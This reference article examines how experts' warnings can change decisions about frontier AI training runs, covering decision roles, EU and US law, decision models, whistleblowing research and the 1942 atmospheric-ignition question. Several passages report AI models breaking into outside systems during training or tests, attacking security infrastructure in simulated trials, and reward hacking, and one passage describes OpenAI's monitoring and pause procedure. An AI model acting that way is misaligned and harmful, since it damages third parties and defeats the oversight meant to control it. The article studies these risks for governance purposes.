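# Expert Warnings About Frontier AI Training and Their Influence on Developers

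## Who decides about an AI training run

An expert warning about frontier AI training is a statement by a relevant expert that a planned or current effort to build a highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) model carries a serious risk. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google. Scientists inside and outside these companies have warned that such models could carry out cyberattacks, help someone make a biological weapon, or escape human control. Most people who give these warnings cannot stop the work, and scientists in nuclear physics, biology and climate research have been in the same position. What a warning can change depends first on who makes the decisions about a training run, and when.

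### What a training run is

A training run is one continuous, planned use of computing power to produce or improve a model. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts.

In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and other data. After each batch, the training software adjusts the weights so that the predictions improve slightly. This process produces the model's general abilities. It is the most expensive and slowest stage, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so postponing it delays a large part of a company's work on a model.

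Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The developer sets tasks, the model attempts them many times, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever the model did in the high-scoring ones. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* describes RL as learning advanced skills by trial, error and feedback. The tasks are set in training environments, software that may give the model files, tools, a place to run code and sometimes network access. RL is part of what developers call post-training. In a passage that Lockwood quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes post-training as the stage in which the company steers how the model behaves.

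### Why harm can come before release

An AI model could hurt people before it is released if its training uses reinforcement learning with tools, because the model takes actions during training and some of them can reach other people's computers. When models only produced text, it was fair to assume that an unreleased model couldn't hurt anyone.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) counts frontier RL runs among the company's highest-risk work because they can combine an advanced model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. RL can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the developer wanted. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. A news article on the website of the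 Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) describes another break-in that involved no customer, in which a model Meta was still developing hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company's configuration error gave it internet access.

Two other risks arise before release. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist. Anthropic postponed its next pre-training run partly to improve protection against theft, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A company can also use a new model to help design the next one. At its extreme, this becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

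### The decisions a warning can aim at

Experts who warn about a training run can ask for at least six different decisions, and stopping the run is only one of them. Different people make these decisions. Titles and procedures vary between companies, so the roles given here are typical.

1. Whether to start. The chief executive and the most senior research leaders settle this, because a frontier run ties up so much of the company's computing power. Anthropic moved the start of its next pre-training run from November 2026 to January 2027.
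2. How large to go. The same people decide, together with whoever allocates the computing capacity. Size can come apart from starting: in August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run and carried on with smaller ones.
3. Which methods and training environments to use. Research leads and engineers make most of these choices, including what data goes in, how the grader works and whether an environment can reach the internet.
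4. Whether to continue. Executives can suspend training for weeks. Technical staff may be able to interrupt a particular activity within minutes.
5. Whether to use the model internally. This falls to executives and research leads. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making the next one more capable.
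6. Whether to release it, to whom, and with which features. Executives decide, usually with advice from safety staff. OpenAI, for example, limited access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities of its model Astra.

The third decision is easy to underrate. Critics have complained that experiments showing bad behaviour in models "entrap" them with artificial set-ups. Amodei replied, again according to Lockwood's notes, that the ordinary training environment may contain the same sort of trap, and that developers may see it only in retrospect. If he is right, an engineer who spots a badly built environment can remove a risk without asking anyone to abandon the run.

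OpenAI has put one version of the fourth decision into a written procedure. Detectors check each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. When these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The company estimates that the monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use when running.

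People who agree that the risk is serious can still disagree about which of the six decisions matters most. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger depends heavily on how developers build and test AI, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, so it is useful to ask how to proceed as well as whether to. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi grants that careless work makes things much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that good operations plus moderate caution will be enough later.

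OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of simulated trials built from very hard tasks, and that Astra, which had more alignment training (training to behave as its developers intend), never did. This is decent evidence that the choice of training method changes how a model behaves. But OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already knew about, and thezvi's worry is about models more capable than Astra.

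### Deciding, advising and having no formal role

A veto is a formal right to stop a decision. A right to advise, or to have one's objection heard, is not a veto, however senior the adviser. A channel is a route by which a warning reaches and affects a decision.

Under those terms, people fall into three groups. The chief executive has a right to decide, as do OpenAI's paged teams within the limits of the 30-minute rule. Safety staff and contracted outside evaluators usually have a right to advise. Everyone else has no formal role, including a university scientist who may know more about the hazard than anyone at the company.

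The company usually writes the rules that give its staff any power to decide. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on Astra because its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities, required it to. But OpenAI can rewrite the framework, and within two weeks it had announced that it would do so, in this case to extend the safeguards. OpenAI executives had also dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times report cited by Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

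In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that the lack of a veto matters a great deal. In the military use of AI research, they see plenty of ethics statements and impact assessments but almost no authority to refuse. They give three reasons why knowledge without authority fails: responsibility is spread across so many people that nobody has to act, competitors gain when one institution holds back, and institutions end up producing paperwork instead of changing their decisions.

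They put the argument into a small model. Suppose $n$ actors share responsibility and each further actor coordinates with probability $\alpha$. The enforceable fraction of responsibility is then

$$\rho = \frac{\alpha^{\,n-1}}{n}.$$

With their default values, $\alpha = 0.95$ and six actors, $\rho$ is about 0.13. Next, each competitor picks a level of restraint $r$ between 0 and 1, given the average restraint $\bar r$ of its rivals, so as to maximise

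$$\beta(1-r)\bar r + \gamma r - \kappa r^2,$$

where $\beta$ is the advantage from holding back less than others, $\gamma$ the reputational reward for restraint and $\kappa$ its cost. If all competitors behave alike, they settle at $r^* = \gamma/(\beta + 2\kappa)$, which is 0.15 with the default values of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6. The model takes the share of harm averted to be the product of $\rho$, $r^*$ and the thoroughness of the ethics review. Even a perfect review therefore averts about 2% of the harm.

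With a veto, $\rho$ becomes 1 and restraint equals whatever level the veto enforces. Sahoo and colleagues built this result into the model by definition, and they chose the other numbers rather than measuring them. The model shows how the three reasons could compound, but not whether advisers in real institutions do as badly as 2%.

The proposal by Sahoo and colleagues would also be hard to extend to training, because it covers the transfer and deployment of research and expressly excludes inquiry itself. It would give scientists a veto, with defined triggers, collective decisions, appeals and protection against retaliation. Even if every laboratory adopted the scheme, a scientist could use it to block a military customer but would still have no say over the training run that produced the model.

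### Who could legally stop a run in December 2026

Amodei writes that losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. In December 2026, developers had very few legal obligations to do so.

The European Union had the strongest powers. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. The Commission's *Article 91* page says it can request documents and information from a provider. Its *Article 93* page says it can also request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of harm on a European scale, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act calls these requests, a recital reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article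 94* page treats them as a means of enforcement.

These powers work mostly through the market rather than directly on training. The rules bind providers that place models on the EU market, which the European Commission defines as making a model available there for the first time. Restriction, withdrawal and recall apply only to models that are on sale or about to be. A request to reduce risk might affect training, for example if the Commission wanted a provider to retrain a model it already sells. Article 93 contains no express power to halt a training run whose model has never reached the market, and it is an open legal question how early in development the risk-reduction clause applies.

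*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that states have led AI regulation in the United States so far. California's frontier law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, notify the state of serious safety incidents and send it summaries of their risk assessments for internal use. The law therefore covers activity inside the company before release, but it only requires disclosure, and no official can use it to halt a training run. New York's RAISE Act, which also centres on safety plans and incident reports, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its main duties were not yet binding in December 2026. Illinois also has a frontier law. Amodei's position is indirect evidence that no state law gives officials the power to block training, because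 he wants states to stay free to go further than Congress but still presented that power as something for new legislation to create. The conclusion depends more on this inference for Illinois than for California, where the law's duties already show that it grants no such power.

Federal measures were voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to models before release (earlier drafts had 90), according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order's access period applies to release rather than training. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the White House to publish the review framework behind the order. Members of Congress had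 been working since the summer to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers training. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: controls inside the company, including monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment; an internal team that checks whether the controls work; an independent outside auditor or evaluator; and an independent board committee that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no statutory duty and appoints no common auditor, though it leaves room for later laws. An auditor can report a fault to the board committee, but the company then decides what to do about it.

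Amodei's November 2026 proposals for a future federal law would go further. He wants developers to assess risk when they start training a new frontier model and again when they start using it internally. According to Mynavi News, he also wants authorities to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

None of these instruments gives an individual scientist the power to stop a run. The EU comes closest to a formal role, since independent experts may carry out evaluations on behalf of its AI Office, but the Commission decides what to do with the findings. The engineers whom OpenAI pages at night can pause an activity because OpenAI tells them to. For everyone else who thinks a run is dangerous, these channels remain:

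- a technical argument that the developer can check for itself
- official scientific advice to a body that does have authority
- the safety staff, board members and outside evaluators who have access to the company
- a voluntary moratorium among the researchers who would do the work
- an open letter to the developers
- pressure through funders, legislators or investors, who can attach conditions or, in the case of legislators, change the law
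- staff letters, refusals to work on a project, and resignations
- disclosure to a regulator or the public, which the law protects in some circumstances

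## How a warning can change a decision

A warning from someone without a veto has to get through six steps to change a training run. Someone has to notice the risk, state it, get the statement to a person who can decide, and convince that person that the risk is real. The risk then has to outweigh the developer's reasons for continuing, and the developer has to keep whatever change it makes. Several of these steps have little to do with how good the argument is.

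### Where warnings get lost

The people best placed to notice a risk usually work for the organisation that creates it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 well-known whistleblowing cases from 1978 to 2020. In at least 90% of them, the whistleblower worked for the organisation at fault. Even an expert scientist outside a company usually can't tell that it has left a network connection open in one of its training environments.

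Insiders who notice a problem may keep quiet. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), staff might hold back even when an outside reviewer asks them directly, because everyone at the company can gain from a product launch or a rise in its market value, and because those with confidentiality agreements may worry about breaching them. The whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample all spoke up eventually, but at least 43% feared retaliation and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act.

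Other people do speak, but so cautiously that nobody recognises a warning. *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, by the political scientist Christoph Meyer (2020), draws on research in which he and his co-authors found that many warnings about wars were vague or hedged. Meyer sees the same fault in warnings about the pandemic in early 2020, and quotes the British scientist Jonathan Ball wondering whether he and his colleagues should have gone on the news and told people that they "ought to be petrified".

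A clear warning can still fail to reach the person who decides. University of Texas at Austin's *Companies That Quiet Employee Opinions Alienate Workers* (2009) describes research by the management scholar Ethan Burris, who studied managers' positions in their units' communication networks. A manager at the edge of the network depends on other employees to pass problems on. People at the top have the opposite problem of receiving too many warnings. Meyer notes that most of the warnings reaching senior officials come with a request for money. For scale, the US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers, according to figures cited by Beri and Baker.

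The decision-maker then has to believe the warning. Meyer writes that officials look for the interest behind a claim and tend to suspect manipulation. A safety researcher who asks for more time for safety research is an easy target for this suspicion, and so is a scientist at a rival company. Past warnings also affect whether a new one is believed. *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, a mathematical study prompted by the World Health Organization's problem of alerting governments to pandemics, treats every warning as a trade-off between getting a response today and keeping a reputation for accuracy. Unfairly, a danger that turns out milder than feared, or that somebody averts, looks like a false alarm afterwards. In 2020, many people in Britain still remembered that critics had accused the country of overreacting to swine flu in 2009.

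Even a successful warning may not influence a company for long. In June 2018, after thousands of employees signed a letter protesting Google's work on Project Maven, a US military programme, the company announced that it would not renew that work. Two months later, it emerged that Google was secretly developing a censored search engine for China. Two employees called objecting to one project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole", as Haydn Belfield (2020) recounts in *Activism by the AI Community*.

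### A simple model of the decision to delay

The remaining step, at which the risk has to outweigh the reasons to go on, is easier to think about with numbers. The model here is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. A developer delays a run if

$$r \times p \times s \times L > C,$$

where

- $p$ is the probability that the run causes serious harm
- $L$ is the total loss if it does
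- $s$ is the share of that loss which the developer counts as its own
- $r$ is the fraction of the risk that delay removes
- $C$ is the cost of delay, meaning what the developer expects to lose by starting or finishing later.

All five are the developer's own estimates, and $L$ and $C$ are in the same units, such as billions of dollars. If $L = 1000$, $r = 0.5$ and $s = 0.2$, the left side is $100p$. With $C = 3$, the developer delays only if it puts the probability of harm above 3%.

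A warning should change $p$ according to how much more likely the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. If $p$ is 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. A warning that is twice as likely if the danger is real raises the odds to 2 to 99, so $p$ becomes about 2%. A warning that is ten times as likely raises them to 10 to 99, so $p$ becomes about 9.2%.

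| Situation | $p$ | $C$ | Left side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1% | 3 | 1 | The run goes on |
| Warning twice as likely if the danger is real | 2% | 3 | 2 | The run goes on |
| Warning ten times as likely if the danger is real | 9.2% | 3 | 9.2 | The developer delays |
| Joint slowdown with rivals | 2% | 1.5 | 2 | The developer delays |

The weak warning was honest, and the developer took it seriously and doubled its estimate of the risk, but still went ahead with the run. To outsiders, this would look exactly like a company ignoring its critics.

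If the developer counts the whole loss as its own, $s = 1$. With $p$ at 1%, the left side is then 5, which exceeds 3 even before any warning. So a developer and its critics can agree on every fact about the hazard and still disagree about delay, because most of the loss would fall on other people.

The channels affect different terms in the inequality. Evidence changes $p$, whether it comes as a technical argument, official advice or an evaluator's test result. Liability and reputation change $s$. A law that makes the developer pay for damage, or an investor who fears a scandal, makes the developer bear more of the loss. In the example, $s$ would have to rise from 0.2 to above 0.6 for the developer to delay at $p = 1\%$, and reputation alone seems unlikely to raise it that much.

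What the warner asks for affects $r$ and $C$. Meyer thinks the best warnings include something the decision-maker can do today, ideally with a range of options. He thinks Imperial College's pandemic model had such a large effect in Britain partly because it showed how deaths might develop under each policy. A request to cut one training environment off from the internet, for example, may have a high $r$ and a small $C$. But $r$ can also be negative, as when a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead. If the developer believes this would happen, evidence that the technology is dangerous becomes a reason to hurry.

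Coordination lowers $C$, since much of the cost of delay is the ground lost to competitors. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition on the premise that competition kept any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes this as the classic prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each company would go on even if it knew that the others had stopped. The last row of the table shows a milder problem, in which the developer prefers to delay if its rivals do but lacks assurance that they will. A warning too weak to stop one company may therefore be strong enough to make a joint agreement hold. At $p = 1\%$, however, the left side is 1, less than even the reduced cost of 1.5, so a promise from rivals wouldn't be enough and something would have to enforce the slowdown.

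Staff departures need an extra term. If going on would drive away people the company needs, and delay would keep them, the developer saves an amount $D$ by delaying, and the condition becomes

$$r \times p \times s \times L + D > C.$$

At $p = 1\%$, a $D$ of just over 2 is enough. Since $D$ doesn't depend on the developer's own estimate of $p$, executives who think the warning is nonsense may still act on it.

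The model leaves out a lot. Executives don't make decisions by multiplying five numbers, and nobody knows $p$ for a frontier run to within a factor of ten. Delay also isn't a yes-or-no choice, as the six decisions a warning can target show. The inequality is mainly useful for identifying which quantity a warning was meant to change.

### Many signatures, one piece of evidence

A statement signed by a thousand experts should move $p$ less than a thousand times as far as one expert's warning, because the signers have usually read the same papers. The effect would be closer to a thousandfold if each had studied the danger separately.

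Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources whose errors go together is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent sources, and that the ceiling is often "remarkably low". The simplest case has $n$ equally precise experts, with the same correlation $q$ between the errors of any two. They are worth

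$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)q}$$

independent experts. With $q = 0.3$, ten experts are worth 2.7, in line with the remark by INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, that ten similar experts may tell a company no more than two or three independent ones. A thousand are worth 3.3. No number of further signatures would take the total past $1/q$, which is also about 3.3.

The same thing happens in the decision model. A report that is three times as likely to appear if the danger is real as it would be if the danger weren't real raises $p$ from 1% to 2.9%, which is slightly too low for the developer to delay the run. If a hundred scientists then sign the report without adding any evidence, $p$ should move very little. If a second team reaches the same result from different data, the odds triple again, $p$ rises to 8.3%, and the developer delays.

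Signatures still have some value. They rule out the possibility that a single author blundered, and Meyer recommends joint letters for people whom decision-makers would otherwise distrust. If the signatories are employees, their number also matters because each of them might leave. A hundred employee signatures can therefore change $D$ a great deal even if they hardly change $p$.

### Warnings that cost their author something

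Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and it binds nobody. A costly signal is an action that requires a sacrifice large enough to deter most people who don't mean it.

The difference affects the ratio that moves $p$. Suppose 60 of 100 experts would sign a statement of concern that required no sacrifice if a danger were real, and 30 would sign it if the danger weren't real (out of general unease, or because a friend asked). The statement is then twice as likely if the danger is real. Suppose also that 10 of the 100 would resign if the danger were real, and only 1 if it weren't. A resignation is then ten times as likely if the danger is real. These are the two warnings in the table, so in this example the resignation stops the run and the statement doesn't, because the expert who resigns gives up more.

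Meyer lists a willingness to take professional risks among the traits of the most effective warners. His example is Mukesh Kapila, a United Nations official who went on BBC radio in 2004 to warn about the killing in Darfur. Kapila is also one of four whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample who received death threats.

A warner's willingness to accept a personal loss is evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong, and some have given up careers for mistaken beliefs. The loss can also be smaller than it looks: whistleblowing improved the career prospects of between 17% and 30% of Beri and Baker's sample. Large losses also deter people from warning. In the example, 90 of the 100 experts would stay in their jobs despite a real danger. Protecting people who warn should therefore lead to more warnings, though each would be slightly weaker evidence. This is probably worthwhile when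 the warner can provide evidence that others can check.

Developers face the same problem when they promise each other restraint, since a rival's pledge lowers $C$ only if they believe it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a larger version, in which the United States wants other countries to trust that it would not use an overwhelming AI advantage against them. Besides costly signals, it considers foreclosure guarantees, which are steps that make the promise difficult or impossible to break later. A company takes a step of this kind if it rents out the computing power it had reserved for a training run, but not if it only publishes a statement.

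### Leaving, speaking up and staying

The economist Albert Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, divided responses to a failing organisation into exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means trying to change things. He counted petitions to management, appeals to a higher authority and protests meant to stir up public opinion as voice, so the term covers nearly every channel open to a worried scientist. Loyalty affects the choice between exit and voice, because a loyal member puts off leaving and has a strong motive to speak up once things get bad enough.

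Exit (leaving an organisation) and voice (complaining to it) can undermine each other. In Hirschman's example, when dissatisfied parents move their children out of a state school, the school loses the people who complained most, and its officials may welcome the reduced criticism. The same could happen at an AI company whose most worried researchers resign. City Ethics, writing about local government, argues that a resignation without "voice after exit" has little or no effect on the organisation left behind, and officials who resign often cite private reasons.

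Hirschman later wrote that he had assumed exit was generally costless and voice was costly, and that the American protests of 1970 made him qualify this view. Exit can also be costly for AI researchers, who may give up valuable shares and sign agreements that restrict what they say afterwards.

Resignations hurt a company more when the people leaving are hard to replace. Belfield attributed the successes of AI activism up to 2019 largely to scarce talent and a shared culture that made researchers willing to act as a group. He cited a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. He also named weak unions and the industry's heavy use of non-disclosure agreements as factors working against activism.

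Belfield assumed that an AI company couldn't keep operating with very few staff, but in June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios. Senior researchers may still be as hard to replace as ever, because writing code is different from knowing which experiment to run next. But if AI systems take over more of the research, $D$ will shrink, and staff will have less leverage just as the models become more dangerous.

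Belfield also observes that employees acted as "veto players" over military AI in practice, though not formally, because companies needed their agreement to begin new work. This suggests that staff have more leverage over whether a training run starts than over whether it continues, since a run in progress goes on unless somebody stops it.

### Who gets a hearing

Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarises three studies by Burris of how managers react to people who speak up. He compared "challenging" voice, which seeks to change accepted practice, with "supportive" voice, which defends it. In a survey of 281 restaurants, employees who challenged were more likely to receive poor performance ratings. In an experiment, 45 business students and professionals playing the manager rated challengers as less loyal and more threatening, and were less inclined to adopt their ideas.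 Among 51 teams of four undergraduates running an imaginary bookshop chain, challengers again received lower ratings and less endorsement. The experiments matter more here than the survey, because the challengers in the restaurants might really have been worse at their jobs.

In *Voice Echoes*, Nieberle and Fladerer (2025) reviewed research on what happens after employees speak up, and found fairly consistent benefits when employees suggested improvements but mixed results when they expressed concern about harm. Managers were more likely to endorse a proposal they saw as well reasoned, feasible, novel and good for the organisation as a whole. Wording may matter as well. In many experiments, the employee objects to a plan the manager has just put forward, and Nieberle and Fladerer suspect that the personal element ("I disagree with your proposal") may cause much of the threat that managers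 feel.

Meyer tells warners to attach a recommendation, but one study in Nieberle and Fladerer's review found that messages combining a concern with a suggestion were received less well than messages containing only one of them, apparently because they take more effort to process. Meyer also found that personal trust helps, but University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows* describes research in which employees close to their managers were no more willing to raise risks, and the managers were no more willing to listen. Meyer studied warnings about wars, while the other researchers studied ordinary workplaces. A frontier AI company is in some ways an ordinary workplace but also deals with catastrophic risks, so it isn't clear whose findings apply to it.

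Evidence on whistleblowers is thinner. In 1995, Near and Miceli's *Effective Whistle-Blowing* described empirical research on what makes whistleblowers succeed as "woefully absent". Near had earlier pointed out that an organisation can easily dismiss an allegation as sour grapes or a fuss about technicalities. Beri and Baker's cases show why the charge of sour grapes proves little. At least a third of their whistleblowers seemed to bear a grudge, but at least 87% also had moral motives, and all of them made successful reports.

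Half of these whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% damaged their career prospects. The sample can't show that internal warnings fail and external ones work, because Beri and Baker drew it from lists of notable cases. Such lists leave out people who went to a newspaper without result and people whose boss quietly fixed the problem.

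Two further differences limit the comparison with AI training. The whistleblowers mostly exposed wrongdoing such as fraud or safety violations, whereas a dangerous training run may break no law. Where the wrongdoing was ongoing and its end date is known, it typically lasted about three years, but a training run may be over in months.

### Four tests of influence

Suppose a scientist warns about a run and the developer then delays it. This is weak evidence that the warning worked, since developers also delay runs because chips arrive late, a model misbehaves or a regulator calls. What one wants to know is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the warning not been given. Nobody can observe this directly, but four tests help:

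1. The change followed the warning, and no rival cause explains it.
2. The decision-maker cited the warning.
3. The change cost the decision-maker something.
4. Comparable actors who received no warning behaved differently.

Belfield describes a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced that they would stop collaborating with KAIST because they feared that its joint centre with an arms company would develop autonomous weapons. KAIST soon stated that it would not work on such weapons. The timing is consistent with the boycott having influenced KAIST, and the statement was plainly a response to it. It is much less clear whether KAIST gave anything up, because it may never have planned to build the weapons. Testing the boycott's effect properly would require comparing KAIST with a similar university that had a similar partner but faced no boycott.

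Citation is the test of influence that a warning can most easily pass without having changed the decision. Meyer points out that when politicians say they are only following expert advice, they obscure choices they have made themselves. An executive can just as easily credit scientists with a delay that the company needed anyway, or deny that a letter from staff influenced a decision it clearly prompted.

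Separating the effect of a warning from other causes is especially hard in AI, where warnings and incidents tend to occur together. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the break-in at Hugging Face had forced his company to pause training, according to Axios. Scientists had been warning about such models for years. The incident may have prompted a pause that the warnings alone could not, or executives may have learned from the warnings how to interpret the incident.

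Comparing those who received a warning with those who did not comes closest to showing what would have happened without it. This is also the hardest method to carry out, because the few frontier developers all hear much the same warnings. It works better in older cases where a warning reached one laboratory or government but not another, or where only one of them had reason to believe it.

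## Technical objections that a developer can check

If a scientist can say exactly how a project would cause harm, and not only that it is dangerous, the people running it can check the claim themselves. They can do a calculation or run an experiment, and then go on, change the plan or stop. They don't have to trust the scientist or wonder about his motives, so this kind of warning can persuade people who would dismiss many others out of suspicion. But a check can look better than it is, and this is hard to judge when the people doing it want to go ahead.

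### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

In July 1942, a small group of theoretical physicists met at Berkeley to work on nuclear weapons. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) names eight of them, including Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski. They hoped an atomic bomb, which gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei, could ignite a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. At a high enough temperature, light nuclei fuse and release still more energy. Teller asked whether the same could happen to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei can also release energy by fusing. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough for it to fuse as well, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

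Bethe described what happened next in a 1991 interview, which Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile sat down and worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". Teller quickly agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he got back. (Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, by the science writer Philip Ball, dates Oppenheimer's trip to July 1943, but Bethe's date fits better with the Berkeley meeting.)

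The question comes down to an energy balance. Suppose a bomb heats a region of air to a temperature $T$. Let $G(T)$ be the rate at which fusion releases energy there, and $L(T)$ the rate at which energy escapes. The reaction can keep itself going only if

$$G(T) > L(T).$$

Energy escapes from the hot region mainly through electrons. Fusion products share their energy with nearby particles, including electrons, and an electron that swerves past a nucleus gives off radiation. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy leaves instead of heating the region. Hotter air fuses faster but also radiates faster, and only a calculation can show which effect is larger.

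Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a report dated August 1946. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed something close to the worst case, in which any two nuclei with enough energy to touch would react and release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), a generous estimate. Even so, they found that at every temperature, losses to radiation "overcompensate the gains due to the reactions", according to the report's summary, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

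Konopinski and his co-authors called the ratio $L/G$ the safety factor, and found it disquieting that the ratio fell as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. But they also calculated that, to reach that point, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius, which meant completely burning over a million kilograms of fissile material. In a region that large, the escaping radiation would also collide with electrons and carry off still more energy.

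Bethe said that the matter was "absolutely clear" before the first bomb test, in July 1945, and that Konopinski had written one or two very good papers on it. Teller was a little less categorical. In October 1945 he wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the first test had carried a greater risk than a hydrogen bomb would, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) notes that the 1946 report left open a remote chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way than it had analysed, and that it called further work highly desirable.

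In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, asked what would have to be different for the Earth to burn. They concluded that the oceans would need about 20 times as much deuterium as they have, and that someone would then have to set off a 20-million-megaton bomb. Their result is more reassuring than the 1946 report because it shows how far the real world is from the dangerous case.

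### Compton's three in a million

According to Bethe, Compton never saw the calculations and kept worrying. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement. She reported that he had decided to stop if the chance of destroying the world was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller, but Kent and Nautilus both give three in a million.

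Bethe thought that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. When Kent asked about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Ball doubts how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent sides with Buck on whether Compton gave the figure, because Compton had every reason to correct her if she had got it wrong and, as far as Kent knows, he never did.

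Whoever is right about the interview, the number can't have come from the physics, because the 1946 report compares energy gained with energy lost and gives no basis for deriving a probability. Compton may have had a threshold in mind and treated the physicists' assurance as meeting it. If so, the man with authority over the project was applying a standard that the people doing the calculation had never heard of.

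Apart from Compton, the case is close to ideal. Teller raised the objection in the room where the work was going on, in front of several people who could test it, and the first check was too quick to delay the work. But because the answer was reassuring, the case doesn't show whether the Manhattan Project would have stopped if Bethe had found the opposite.

### Collider projects that judged their own safety

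The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, collides gold nuclei. In 1999, shortly before it began operating, some members of the public worried that it might create something that would destroy the Earth. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied in print that such a disaster was "not plausible", but this only brought more enquiries from the press, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Brookhaven's director then asked Wilczek and three other physicists to investigate: Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, and Jack Sandweiss of Yale. The panel had finished by the end of September.

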